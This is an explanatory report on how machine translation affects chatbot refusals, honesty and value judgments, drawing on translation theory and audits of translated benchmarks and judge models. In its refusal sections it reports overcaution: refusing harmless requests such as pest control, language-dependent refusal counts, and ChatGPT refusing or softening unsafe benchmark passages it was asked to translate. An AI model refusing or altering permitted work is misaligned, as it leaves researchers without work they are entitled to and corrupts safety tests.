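# Do refusals, honesty and value judgments survive machine translation?

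## How machine translation enters a deployed model

Machine translation is the use of software to convert text from one language into another. Some chatbots and assistants built on large language models now use it. The software can translate a person's message into English before the model receives it, translate the model's English answer into the person's language, or do both.

Developers train these models, mostly in English, to decline some requests, tell the truth and handle contested questions with care. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found about ten times as much safety research on English as on Mandarin Chinese, the second most studied language. It also examined 24 highly ranked models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty supported many languages, but only five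 reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language. In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found the same concentration on English in tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers, and warned that a model that behaves safely in English may not do so in other languages.

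When a person reaches the model through a translator, the model may be working in English, the language developers tested it in, while the person uses another language.

### Four routes for one question

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five farm-advice services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. It gives the example of a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who is waiting for late rains and asks, "Ni wakati gani mzuri wa kupanda maharagwe yangu?" ("When is the best time to plant my beans?"). Her question can reach a model in four ways.

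In direct use, the model reads the user's Swahili and replies in Swahili, with no translator in between. Jacaranda Health, an organisation with offices in Nairobi, built a Swahili health model called UlizaLlama for this purpose, with funding from Canada's International Development Research Centre. General-purpose models can also do this. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives scores on Global-MMLU, a knowledge test in 42 languages, as a percentage of each model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba, while the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 94.0% in Swahili and 87.0% in Yoruba.

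With input translation only, a translator turns the farmer's question into English, and she reads the model's reply untranslated. The reply may be in English, which suits someone who reads English more easily than she writes it. A developer can also instruct the model to always reply in one language, such as Swahili, in which case the model reads the translated English question and writes the Swahili itself.

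In the reverse setup, only the model's output is translated. The farmer writes to the model directly, in Swahili or in whatever English she knows. The model answers in English, and a machine translation system translates the answer into Swahili.

The farm services mostly do both. Software transcribes the farmer's spoken question, and a translator turns the transcript into English. The system then fetches a weather forecast, and the model finds the relevant planting advice and writes an answer in English. A translator turns the answer into Swahili, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud five to eight seconds after the farmer finishes speaking. Commercial software works the same way. ServiceNow's *Microsoft Azure OEM for Dynamic Translation in Now Assist* describes a workplace assistant that detects the user's language, works in English and translates its reply back.

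| Arrangement | What the model reads | What the model writes | What the farmer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Her Swahili | Swahili | The model's own words |
| Input translation only | A translator's English | English or Swahili | The model's own words |
| Output translation only | Her own Swahili or English | English | A translator's Swahili |
| Both | A translator's English | English | A translator's Swahili |

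Any arrangement that includes a translator counts as translated use. Developers choose it for practical reasons. *Kissan-Dost* (2026), a paper on a WhatsApp farm chatbot, justifies translating into English by citing earlier findings that models often reason more reliably in that language. Collis and colleagues add that most good agricultural material exists only in English, and that models still perform poorly in the languages with the least text. Some of the teams they describe are now testing models that translate and reason in a single step for Swahili and Hindi, largely to reduce delay. Without a separate translator, there would be one fewer place to look for errors.

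The developer of such a service knows that it includes a translator, but users can also add one that the developer doesn't know about. Google's *Translate as you type* describes a phone keyboard that translates text inside any app that accepts typing, so the app receives only the finished translation. Google's *Translate pages and change Chrome languages* describes how the browser translates the page on display. A farmer who uses both gets the question and the answer translated, while the developer's records show both in English.

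Messaging apps can also introduce machine translation without the developer's knowledge. Meta's *Introducing Message Translations on WhatsApp* (2025) announced a feature that translates messages on the phone, where WhatsApp cannot see the result. The six launch languages on Android did not include Swahili. A developer who estimates the number of Swahili-speaking users from the language of incoming messages will miss everyone who translates before sending, and testing the model in Swahili will not show how it responds to those users' translated messages.

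### How a translator writes, and where it slips

A neural translator is a network that has learned from many pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages. It converts the source sentence into lists of numbers, then writes the translation one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes how probable every possible next token is, given the source and what it has written so far. For a source text x and a translation y with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole translation is the product of these steps:

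P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

A dedicated translation model predicts tokens and favours probable wording, which can be fluent but wrong. A general-purpose language model translates in much the same way, but it has learned from far more varied text and takes written instructions. A developer can name the two languages and ask for the translation alone, or can add who is speaking to whom and why.

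This flexibility seems to help. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) compared ten systems on film and television dialogue in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. All the language models except the smallest beat the dedicated translation systems. Yet every system preserved the literal content better than the speaker's intent and tone, and did worst on politeness and social fit.

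Machine translators are weaker in low-resource languages, which have little text for training models and translators. A language can have many speakers and still be low-resource. *Beyond English* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) sorted languages by their share of the training data of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. High-resource languages averaged 1,240 million tokens each, while low-resource languages, including Swahili, averaged about five million. With so little text, a translator's training data contains few or no examples of rare words, local crop names and variant spellings.

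Collis and colleagues report that offering a service in Swahili was relatively straightforward, while Gikuyu, another Kenyan language, remained hard. Three of the organisations collected 275 hours of Gikuyu speech from more than 500 farmers and trained a good speech recogniser on the portion that passed checks. When they connected it to a translator, quality fell sharply. The likely cause was that different models write the mark over some Gikuyu vowels differently. The translations changed substantially depending on how the mark was written.

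Errors also occurred in Hindi, which has much more text. When a farmer said "mushroom" with a Hindi accent, the transcript showed a similar-sounding word, which was translated into English as "mosquitoes", so the service looked up the wrong subject. Two of the best available machine translators translated some spellings of the Hindi word for paddy as "money".

Many translators also work one sentence at a time. *Beyond the Sentence* (2025), a survey of attempts to use wider context, reports that sentence-level systems often fail on pronouns and on words that speakers omit because listeners can infer them. For example, the Swahili verb form "anakunywa" means "he drinks" or "she drinks", and the translator has to choose one in English. If the farmer mentions her sister in one sentence and uses the verb in the next, a translator that is given only the second sentence has to guess.

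Context does not guarantee a correct translation. In one test item from *Translate With Care* (2025), Carl is a programmer and Susan is a musician, but the translator Seamless still produced "She writes code." Explicit instructions help more than context alone. On a set of difficult dialogues, Haznitrama and Oh found that seven systems met 36.4% of the criteria for a successful translation when given only the sentence. Adding a description of the scene raised that to 40.3%, and a fuller brief on purpose, tone and culture raised it to 51.3%.

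### Refusal, honesty and value judgment

Ordinary translation errors, such as a wrong crop name, can change behaviour that the developer deliberately trained, and so can subtler ones.

A model refuses when it declines to do what a person asks. If the farmer asked for a letter in her neighbour's name, with a false signature, to claim the neighbour's share of subsidised seed, the model should refuse. Over-refusal is the mistake of refusing a harmless request. For example, she might ask how to kill the weevils in her stored beans and get no help because the question mentions poison.

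Honesty here means making true statements and expressing confidence that matches the evidence the model has. If the forecast gives a 60% chance of rain next week, an honest answer to the farmer is that rain is likely but not certain. Saying "It will rain on Tuesday" would be dishonest on that evidence, even if it did rain that day.

A value judgment answers a question on which reasonable people differ because they weigh things differently. The farmer might ask whether to take a job in Nairobi or stay near her ageing father. No fact settles this, and the model's reply will give more weight to some considerations than to others.

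A model's lean towards warmth or accuracy already varies with language when people use it directly. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) analysed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages, adjusting for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. Claude leaned most towards warmth and encouragement in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards accuracy and challenge in English and Russian. Two people asking about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might come away with different ideas of how good it is. Anthropic does not yet know the cause, but suggests that the amount and kind of training text in each language may play a part. It also leaves open how much of the variation is desirable, since conversational norms differ between languages.

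### Four points where a difference can arise

Translating a user's request can change its meaning. The Swahili word "dawa" can mean medicine or pesticide. If a translator turns a farmer's question about spraying beans into one about "drugs", even a model that behaves consistently may refuse, or may answer a question the farmer never asked.

The language in which the model works is another source of difference. Evidence from inside models differs from the evidence in their answers. *LinguaMap* (2026) summarises several studies in which models processed other languages through internal representations close to English. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) supports this with experiments in 11 languages that cut off models' written reasoning partway through to see how early the right answer had formed. The path towards the answer broadly resembled the English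 one in every language, though the effect was weaker in low-resource languages.

Similar internal processing across languages does not guarantee similar behavior. *Cross Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts in English and none in Swahili when tested for social bias. The model's readiness to refuse therefore depended heavily on the language of the prompt, though the counts alone don't show how many of the English refusals were warranted.

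Translating a model's output can change the answer after the model has produced it. Swahili has words for "perhaps", but if the translator omits one, a forecast can read as a promise. A polite refusal can come out rude, or so vague that it reads as consent.

The remaining point is when answers are judged, which affects only what researchers observe. Another language model often judges whether an answer was a refusal, was true, or favoured one value over another. In Anthropic's study of values, a Claude model assigned the labels. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the company had tested for language bias in the labelling but could not fully rule it out. Part of the gap between Hindi and Russian could therefore come from the labelling.

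Most studies of behaviour across languages cover only some of these points. Researchers translate English prompts into Swahili or another language, give them directly to the model and label the answers. This tests the model's behaviour in Swahili and the judging, but not output translation. The prompts are also translated from English into Swahili, whereas the farmer's question needs translation from Swahili into English. The results therefore describe something close to direct use, with questions in a translator's wording, rather than a translated service.

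The difference matters because a model may keep its English behaviour better when a request is translated into English than when it arrives in the original language. Most safety training is in English, and GPT-5.2 refused the farmer's request in English. Translating first can also improve accuracy. Mondshine and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their figures work out at about 57% correct when Swahili items were first translated into English and about 46% when they were left in Swahili.

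Translating into English first does not always help. On Hindi questions that the model had to answer from a passage, translating everything into English cut the score from about 0.62 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) tested how well models match claims to existing fact-checks. Translation into English helped in most cases, but a model trained in more languages did better on the original text. Newer models have also narrowed the knowledge gap for Swahili, according to Anthropic's scores, though these scores don't measure refusals. In languages such as Gikuyu, where models perform poorly without translation and need it most, machine translation is also poor.

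## What translation scholars mean by equivalence

Judging whether a refusal survived translation requires deciding what the translation has to preserve. Two languages rarely allow the same wording, so the comparison has to rest on something else, such as the text's meaning, its effect on the reader or its purpose. Translation scholars discuss this problem under the term "equivalence", and they disagree about it.

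### Nida on form and effect

Eugene Nida was an American linguist who advised Bible translators. His *Principles of Correspondence* (1964) describes two directions a translator can take. One is formal equivalence, which means staying close to the wording and structure of the original. The translator translates nouns as nouns, keeps sentences whole, uses the same word for each important term throughout, and translates idioms literally. Where Paul tells the Romans to greet one another with a "holy kiss", the translator writes "holy kiss" and adds a footnote about greetings in New Testament times.

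Dynamic equivalence aims to give readers of a translation a relationship to the message similar to the one the original readers had. In J. B. Phillips's English New Testament, Paul tells the Romans to give one another "a hearty handshake all around" instead of a "holy kiss". For readers who have never seen snow, "white as snow" can become "white as egret feathers", if that is their expression for something very white. Nida defined such a translation as "the closest natural equivalent to the source-language message". "Equivalent" refers to the original message and "natural" to the reader's language, while "closest" rules out a loose paraphrase when a closer translation would sound just as natural. Many translations fall somewhere between formal and dynamic equivalence.

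Nida later preferred the term "functional equivalence", which emphasizes a text's function. This change matters for chatbots because a refusal can serve its function even if the user is furious.

In the same book, Nida argued that a translation's accuracy can't be judged apart from what its intended readers understand. He also thought a very free translation could be more dangerous than a very literal one, particularly when a clever translator conceals a slant. Readers can often tell when a clumsy literal translation is wrong. Errors in fluent machine translation aren't deliberate, but they can be as hard to spot as a concealed slant.

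An obvious objection to equal effect is that nobody can observe it. Matthew Arnold, the Victorian poet and critic, advised translators of the *Iliad* not to try for it, since no one can tell how the poem affected its first hearers. Bible Research, a website on Bible translation, points out that Nida credited Arnold with the opposite view, based on a quotation that Arnold never wrote. Nida did concede that translators aren't always sure how the original audience responded.

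Juliane House, a linguist at the University of Hamburg, argued in *Translation Quality Assessment* (2001) that reading-aloud tests, ratings and similar measures of response had all failed to capture the quality of a translation. These measures also took little account of the original, so they could not show whether the text that readers liked was a translation of it.

Arnold's point has less force for a chatbot than for Homer, because the original's readers are still alive. A researcher can ask people who read the English answer whether the model agreed to help, or which number they would dial, and then ask people who read the Swahili the same questions. The researcher can also use Arnold's own remedy and ask people who know both languages well. House's complaint about the missing original still holds, because two groups of readers can react alike to messages that differ, so somebody also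 has to compare the texts.

### Reiß and Vermeer on purpose

Two German scholars, Katharina Reiß and Hans Vermeer, wanted translators to start from what the translation is for. Reiß and Vermeer (2014), in *Towards a General Theory of Translational Action*, a book that first came out in German in 1984, use the Greek word *skopos* for this purpose and write their main rule as a function:

Trl. = f(Sk)

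A translation depends on its purpose, which depends on its recipients. One text can therefore have several good translations. Someone who translates the first chapter of Genesis as a magical text should reproduce the sound of the words as closely as possible, while someone who translates it to inform readers should convey the meaning. A translation must also be coherent with the original, but fulfilling its purpose takes priority.

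On this view, equivalence is a special case of adequacy. Reiß and Vermeer call a translation adequate if the translator's choices suit its purpose, whatever that is. It is equivalent only if it can serve the same communicative function in its own culture as the original did in the source culture. A translation that adapts a novel for adults into a children's book can be adequate without being equivalent.

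Some translation scholars illustrate equivalence with a sign on German railway tracks, "Überschreiten der Geleise verboten". The English "It is forbidden to cross the lines" gives the same information but sounds strange, whereas "Don't cross the lines" has the effect of an ordinary warning.

A translator may also have good reason to change a text's function. Anthony Pym's textbook *Exploring Translation Theories* (2014) gives the example of *Mein Kampf*, which Hitler wrote largely to win converts. Most publishers today would rather present it as a historical document, with notes. Equivalence therefore doesn't guarantee that a text is good or safe. If a model gives a harmful answer in English, an equivalent translation will be harmful too.

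The main difficulty with the theory is deciding whose purpose counts. Pym observes that the rule could refer to the client's reasons, the reader's needs or the translator's own idea of what the text is for. Reiß and Vermeer let a client set the purpose and the translator accept it. Christiane Nord, who translated their book into English, adds a duty of loyalty to everyone involved, including the author and the readers. House criticizes the theory more harshly, arguing that its supporters never defined "function" precisely enough to test it and that they reduced the original to an offer of information that a translator may accept or reject.

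The original has to count for something when a translator sits between a user and a chatbot. Suppose the Kenyan bean farmer requests the forged letter through a translating keyboard. She is the client, and her purpose is to get the letter. A translator that served only this purpose could reword the request so that the signature sounded genuine, but the developer wants the model to recognise the forgery and decline. Loyalty to everyone involved doesn't resolve the conflict, because the farmer and the developer want opposite things. Comparing the translation with what she typed would at least show whether the translator had changed her request.

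### House on comparing two texts

House's model provides such a comparison. The analyst first describes the original under three headings. Field is the subject and the social activity. Tenor is the relationship between writer and reader, and the writer's attitude to the content. Mode is the channel, spoken or written, and how far the text lets the reader take part. The analyst also identifies the genre, the class of texts that share a purpose, and uses all this to work out the individual text's function. The analyst then examines the translation in the same way and notes where the two differ. For instance, if a translator dropped "perhaps" from a weather forecast, the analyst would record a change in tenor.

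How much has to match depends on the kind of translation. In an overt translation, such as that of a classic foreign novel, readers know the text comes from another setting. The translator keeps close to its wording, register and genre, but can only give readers access to the function it had in its original setting. A covert translation works in its new setting as an original would. It has to keep the genre and function, and the translator may change the wording and register to do so.

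A chatbot's translated answer is usually a covert translation. The farmer hears a reply to her question in Swahili and may not know that a model first wrote it in English. A web page she asks her browser to translate is closer to overt translation, because she knows the original was in another language and may make allowances for an odd phrase.

For covert translation, House allows a "cultural filter", which adjusts a text for differences in how two communities communicate. She wants translators to assume the cultures are compatible unless research shows otherwise. Her own evidence comes from several studies of English and German, which used different data and methods and found that German speakers tend to be more direct and explicit than English speakers, focus more on content and rely less on set polite phrases. These findings would not justify similar changes in a translation into Swahili.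 If a translator manipulates a text without such evidence, House calls the result a "covert version" and no longer counts it as a translation.

### Equivalence by degrees

Some scholars doubt that equivalence is the right standard. Andrew Chesterman, whom Pym quotes, argues that a translation needs only enough similarity for its purpose, and that asking for more wastes effort. Pym answers that readers who can't see the original assume the translation is equivalent, rather than measuring its similarity, because checking would be too much work.

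The farmer depends on that kind of trust, and some of what she needs to know is either right or wrong, such as the phone number to call for help. Other features vary by degree, such as how likely the forecast makes rain sound. A useful standard therefore has to name the features that must match, because a single overall judgement, or a numerical score of the kind researchers give translations, could hide the loss of an important word.

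Equivalence can also work in only one direction. Pym discusses a German translation of "Eton" as "one of the elite English schools". This helps German readers, but a person translating the phrase back into English would have many schools to choose from. The helpful wording would therefore look like an error in back-translation, while a literal translation that puzzled its readers could be translated back into the exact original.

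### A refusal and three other answers

Refusing is a speech act, something a person does by speaking, like promising or apologising. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished the words a speaker uses, the act the speaker performs with them, and their effect on the hearer. For a refusal to work, the hearer must recognise it as a refusal but need not like it. Researchers can therefore check whether readers of a translation still recognise the refusal, which is a narrower test than whether the translation has the whole effect that Nida had in mind.

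People often perform such acts indirectly. Pym borrows an example from the linguist Ernst-August Gutt in which Mary says, "The back door is open." A listener who knows about the risk of thieves understands that they should close it. The philosopher Paul Grice called such unstated meaning implicature, and Pym suggests that the conventions behind it may differ between cultures.

Refusals depend heavily on these conventions. In Japanese, "muzukashii desu" ("it is difficult") is a common way to turn down a request. Translated literally, it can leave an English reader thinking the answer might still be yes. A translator can make the refusal clearer, but for Reiß and Vermeer, having the same effect isn't enough to make a translation equivalent. They don't accept "There is a terrible draught!" as an equivalent of the German "Mach die Tür zu!" because the style is too different, even though it might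 get a door closed just as well as "Close the door, please".

Suppose the model refuses to write the farmer's letter by replying, "I'm afraid I can't help with that, because the signature would be false." A word-for-word Swahili translation might begin "Ninaogopa siwezi kusaidia", which means that the model is frightened and unable to help. The farmer might think the software is faulty and try again. "Samahani, sitaandika barua hii" ("Sorry, I will not write this letter"), followed by the reason, departs from the English wording but makes the refusal clear.

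A crisis referral can fail even when the translator gets every word right. An answer written for an American in despair might end with "Call or text 988 now", the US national crisis line number. A close translation keeps the number, but calling it from Kenya won't reach that service. Nida wrote that when a text is meant to make people act, the translator must leave no room for misunderstanding. A successful translation for a Kenyan reader would also replace 988 with a Kenyan crisis line and explain how to reach it. Replacing local references in this way is called transcreation, and some researchers use it to prepare test prompts.

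The translator can't safely choose the crisis line number from the language alone, because a Swahili speaker might be in Mombasa, Dar es Salaam or Minneapolis, where 988 is correct. The service has to supply the person's location. If it can't, the model should ask which country the person is in and meanwhile direct them to local emergency services.

House's findings apply to a German version of the medical example. An English answer about a rash might read, "It's probably nothing serious, but you might want to have that looked at." A close German translation of the advice is "aber vielleicht möchten Sie das untersuchen lassen" ("but perhaps you would like to have that examined"), which a German reader could take as optional. "Aber Sie sollten es untersuchen lassen" ("but you should have it examined") is more direct and conveys the intended strength of the advice.

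Both German versions should keep "wahrscheinlich" ("probably"). In the English sentence, "probably" shows how strong the evidence is, while "might want to" is mostly politeness. A translator may adjust the politeness, but also removing "probably" because Germans supposedly like directness would change the medical claim.

The last case is a moral verdict. The model answers the farmer's question about the job in Nairobi and her ageing father with "You don't owe it to your father to turn the job down." The usual Swahili verb for owing, "kudaiwa", suggests a debt, so a close translation could sound like a remark about money. "Si kosa kukubali kazi hiyo, ingawa baba yako anazeeka" ("It is not wrong to accept that job, although your father is growing old") keeps the verdict in different words.

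A translator might go further, decide that the answer will sound cold in Kenya, and write instead that a good daughter stays near her father. That sentence could be natural Swahili, but Nida and House would both reject it because it changes the original's meaning.

### Should the verdict itself change?

The model could also give a different verdict in Swahili when no translator is involved, and it is harder to say whether it should. There is little to dispute in refusals such as the farmer's, because forging a signature wrongs her neighbour whatever language she uses to ask for the letter. Some refusals depend on local law, but then the user's country matters rather than the language, so a person in Nairobi should get the same response in English and Swahili.

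People who want value judgments to stay the same across languages can make a similar argument. If the farmer asks about the job in English on Monday and in Swahili on Tuesday, her father's situation hasn't changed. She would have reason to distrust a model whose advice changed with the language. A model that infers her values from her language also treats millions of Swahili speakers as if they agreed about family duty.

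Adaptation is also a problem when readers can't tell it has happened. Pym reports that critics of Nida's approach object to changing "lamb of God" to "seal of God" for Inuit readers, because this hides where the text came from and deceives its readers. Similarly, people who received moral advice adjusted to their language would have no way of knowing that others had received different advice.

Supporters of local fit can reply that a single verdict also comes from a particular culture, since much of a model's training and testing is in English. House suspects that when translators aim for universal norms of communication, they often end up with North American and northern European ones. She is writing about style, but a similar worry applies to values. Advice that gives great weight to personal choice may seem neutral to the developer but one-sided to the farmer, and it may also be bad advice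 if her father has no pension and no one else to look after him.

But the pension is a circumstance, and a model can take it into account in any language. Both sides could accept different verdicts for different circumstances. They still disagree about cases in which the facts are the same but most people in one community would give more weight to family duty. The case for local fit is stronger if a person's language is good evidence of what she values, and if a good adviser should defer to those values. Even then, her own answer would be better evidence than her language. When she hasn't said what matters to her, the case for giving the same verdict in every language seems stronger, though translation theory can't settle the question. House herself keeps the analysis of texts separate from social judgments about them.

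Whichever side is right, a model used through translation tends to give the same verdict everywhere, because it reads an English question and may have no sign that it came from Embu County. A developer who wanted the verdict to suit the farmer's local context would have to give the model her country, her original words or some other information about her situation. Letting the translator adapt the verdict would be worse, since the developer would no longer know what advice the farmer had received.

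### Working criteria

The criteria below apply both to a model's answers to the same request in two languages and to an answer before and after output translation. A change in the second column is a flip, meaning the model's behaviour differs between the two conditions. The third column lists changes that a researcher should allow.

| Behaviour | What must stay the same | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
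| Refusal | Whether the model declines, helps in part or helps fully; whether the person can tell; whether any referral works where they are | Politeness, directness, the order of apology and reason |
| Honesty | The factual claims, how likely each one sounds, and any warning that affects what the person should do | Sentence structure, idioms, polite phrases that carry no doubt |
| Value judgment | Which option the answer favours, how firmly, and the main reasons, given the same facts about the person | Examples, forms of address, warmth of tone |

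For refusals and factual claims, a flip means that something went wrong in at least one of the two conditions, possibly the English one. For example, if the model refuses a question in English that it should answer, but answers it in Swahili, the Swahili response is the better one.

If a value judgment reverses between an English answer and its translation, the translator has made an error. A model may also give different verdicts when people ask the same question in different languages. Whether that is a fault depends on whether a model's judgments should fit local values, which is disputed, so researchers should report the change separately from any judgment about it.

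## Studies of the measuring tools: translation scores and judges

To count flips, a researcher has to decide for thousands of texts whether a translation kept the meaning and whether an answer was a refusal. People who read both languages well can do this, but they are slow and expensive, and for some languages hard to find. Most studies therefore automate part of the work, using one program to score the translations and a judge model to label the answers.

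This software makes mistakes, and not equally often in every language, so some apparent flips come from the tools.

### Marking errors by hand

Professional linguists often assess translations with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a system for classifying errors. The annotator compares the translation with the original, highlights each error, and gives it a category and a severity. Accuracy errors change, add or leave out meaning, while fluency errors concern grammar, spelling or style. An error is minor if readers can still understand the text and major if it damages the meaning. Some versions add a critical level for errors that make the text unfit for use.

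Researchers can turn these marks into a score. A common scheme charges 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, then adjusts for length:

score = 100 − 100 × (penalty points ÷ number of words)

Suppose ten farmers each receive a 100-word answer about planting fungicide-coated bean seed. Every answer should contain the warning "Usile mbegu hizi" ("Do not eat these seeds"). Without the letters "si", the warning becomes "Ule mbegu hizi" ("You should eat these seeds").

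One translator writes an awkward phrase in each of the ten answers and makes no other mistake, so every answer scores 99 and the set averages 99. Another translator writes nine flawless answers but drops the "si" in the tenth, which then tells a farmer to eat poisoned seed. That answer scores 95, so the second set averages 99.5, higher than the first.

Some schemes deduct 25 points for a critical error, which would lower the second average to 97.5. That would put the two translators in the right order, but 97.5 still looks like a good mark. The list of errors is more useful than the score, because a reader who sees only the average can't tell that the translator reversed a warning.

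Real test sets contain such changes. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark 225 items in nine languages. The items came from EU20, a collection of five English benchmarks (standard tests for language models) translated into 20 European languages by DeepL. In one item, the answer option "Wrong", a moral verdict, had become "Faux", French for "false". In a Danish science question, a shorter distance had become a shorter time, and in a Slovenian arithmetic problem, feet had become metres. In each case, a model answered the English item correctly but got the translated one wrong.

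The French item is the most worrying for a study of value judgments because it is no longer a moral question. This change in the question would make the model seem to hold a different moral view in French.

Marking by hand also has weaknesses. Only one linguist worked on each language, so there is no measure of how often two would have agreed. Annotators can also blame the translator for an error in the original. For example, one English question had "terrestrial plants" where it evidently meant "terrestrial planets", and the German translation repeated the mistake.

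### Scores from a program

COMET is a neural network that has learned from people's ratings of translations. It takes the original text s, the machine translation t and a reference translation r that a person has written or edited, and predicts the rating q that a person would give:

predicted q = f(s, t, r)

Training adjusts f to minimize the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. A later version, xCOMET-XXL, gives a score between 0 and 1 and highlights the words it classifies as errors.

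Reference translations can also contain errors. For *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), annotators rechecked FLORES+, a collection of translated sentences that researchers use as references when they test machine translators. They found 13 critical errors in Jinghpaw (a language of northern Myanmar), four in Japanese, one in South Azerbaijani and none in Asante Twi. On an MQM-based score, only the Asante Twi translations passed the 90% threshold. When a reference contains an error, a correct machine translation would differ from it and could lose marks.

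A live service has no reference translation, because nobody has translated the farmer's question in advance. Quality estimation leaves out r and predicts the rating from only the original and the translation. A service could compute this score in the background and ask her to rephrase if it was low.

A high estimate is harder to interpret. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) compared three translations of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, into German, Spanish, French, Italian and Romanian. One was by DeepL, one was by ChatGPT, and one was a Google translation that people had edited. xCOMET-XXL, used without a reference translation, gave DeepL's version the highest median score in all five languages. In Romanian, DeepL's version scored 0.93 and the edited version scored 0.88.

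DeepL's text may have been better, but the researchers suspect that it scored higher because its phrasing suited the metric. Either way, a researcher who relied on the score would have discarded the version that people had checked.

Longer translations also tended to score lower in the same audit. For one German benchmark, the correlation between length and score was about −0.75, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Some of this is expected because longer texts have more room for errors. Still, a one-line refusal and a page of advice can get different scores even if the translator handled both equally well.

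Researchers also ask general-purpose language models to mark errors as a linguist would. Thellmann and colleagues compared four such models and xCOMET-XXL with the professional marks on the 225 items, using F1 scores. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a program finds most of the marked errors and adds few marks of its own. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 0.55 and xCOMET-XXL 0.28. Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 scored between 0.13 and 0.23.

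GPT-5.2 found only 44% of the stretches of text that the linguists had marked. Some of the mismatch is harmless, since two annotators can notice the same problem and highlight different words. But in a few items that the researchers checked by hand, GPT-5.2 sometimes missed subtle differences in meaning, which could easily include a change involving "probably" or "si". Its agreement with the linguists ranged from 0.34 in one language to 0.78 in another. Newer models may do better, but the variation between languages is a reason to test them in each one.

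### Back-translation as a check

A researcher who can't read Swahili can check a Swahili translation by having it translated back into English and comparing the result with the original. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) used this as one of several checks on security-related test prompts that people had translated and adapted for Korea.

Back-translation would probably catch the seed error, since "Ule mbegu hizi" comes back as an instruction to eat the seeds. It could easily miss the French error, because "C'est faux" often becomes "That's wrong" in English, which uses "wrong" for both false statements and immoral acts. The back-translation would match the original exactly, even though the French exam no longer contained a moral question.

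The check also produces false alarms. A helpful adaptation, such as the German explanation of "Eton", isn't translated back into the original wording. And if the second translator makes a mistake, a good translation looks bad. A mismatch is therefore a reason to look at the text again, but it doesn't show which of the two translations caused it.

### What the audits found

*Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* examined all five EU20 benchmarks in all 20 languages. ARC, a set of short school science questions, scored highest, with a median xCOMET-XXL score of 0.97 or 0.98 in every language. Yet when three language models checked the same translations, at least two of them flagged an accuracy error in roughly 90 to 250 of every 1,000 ARC items, depending on the language. They rated about 74% of those errors as major. A median can stay near 1 even when a sizeable minority of items are faulty.

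These error counts are rough because the three models were GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 and Mistral Large, which later matched the linguists poorly. If the counts are even approximately right, they matter for honesty research, because TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, had accuracy errors in 146 to 303 of every 1,000 items. Three-quarters of those errors were major.

The audit also found missing answer options, a simpler fault that a program can detect in any language by checking for empty fields. In HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short text, 327 of the 10,042 validation items had lost at least one option in at least one language.

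To see how much translation errors affect results, the later study used 651 translated items and 4,993 answers from eight models. It estimated the chance of a correct answer with a logistic regression:

Pr(correct) = σ(β₁T + β₂S + β₃E + C)

T is 1 if the translation contains an error, S is 1 if the English original has a flaw, and E is 1 if the model solved the item in English. C covers differences between languages, benchmarks and models, and σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. E matters because hard questions may also be hard to translate. Without it, the regression could attribute a wrong answer to a translation error when the model would have failed the question anyway.

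Accuracy was about 6 to 8 percentage points lower on items with a translation error, depending on which language model marked the errors. Among items that the tested model had solved in English, the difference was 6 to 11 points. GPT-5.2 marked at least one error in the items behind 63% of the translated answers, and accuracy on those items was 6.76 points lower. If the errors caused the whole difference, they lowered overall accuracy by about 0.63 × 6.76 = 4.3 points. The study is correlational, however, and something else about the faulty items could explain part of the difference.

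The ranking of the eight models hardly changed when the researchers estimated what each would have scored without translation errors. A developer could therefore still use a flawed translation to choose between models, but not to compare English with Danish, because the errors lower only the Danish result.

The researcher also cannot simply add four points back. Thellmann and colleagues cite earlier work by Choenni and colleagues, who found that machine-translated tests can make models look more capable than they are, particularly in low-resource languages. Better translation is a more direct remedy. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes an automated method in which models propose and rank several translations of each item. It reports better translations of popular benchmarks than the existing ones and more accurate test results.

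All these figures concern right and wrong answers, and the regression left out TruthfulQA. Refusal tests have an additional problem. If a translator garbles a request for a bomb recipe, the model may give a harmless answer because it never received the dangerous request, and the researcher would record this as good behaviour.

Translation is common in multilingual benchmarks. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 for safety and ten for general ability. Only eight consisted entirely of material people had written in the language being tested. Two consisted entirely of translations from English, two were entirely synthetic, and 25 mixed methods. Nine of the ten general ability benchmarks focused on low-resource languages, but only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks did.

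The review gives an example of how translation can damage a safety test before it is used on any model. The developers of SafetyBench, a Chinese and English benchmark, first tried to translate it with ChatGPT, which refused some unsafe passages and altered others. A harmful answer option that has been softened no longer works as a test, though it may still read well. The developers switched to Baidu Translate, an ordinary translation service.

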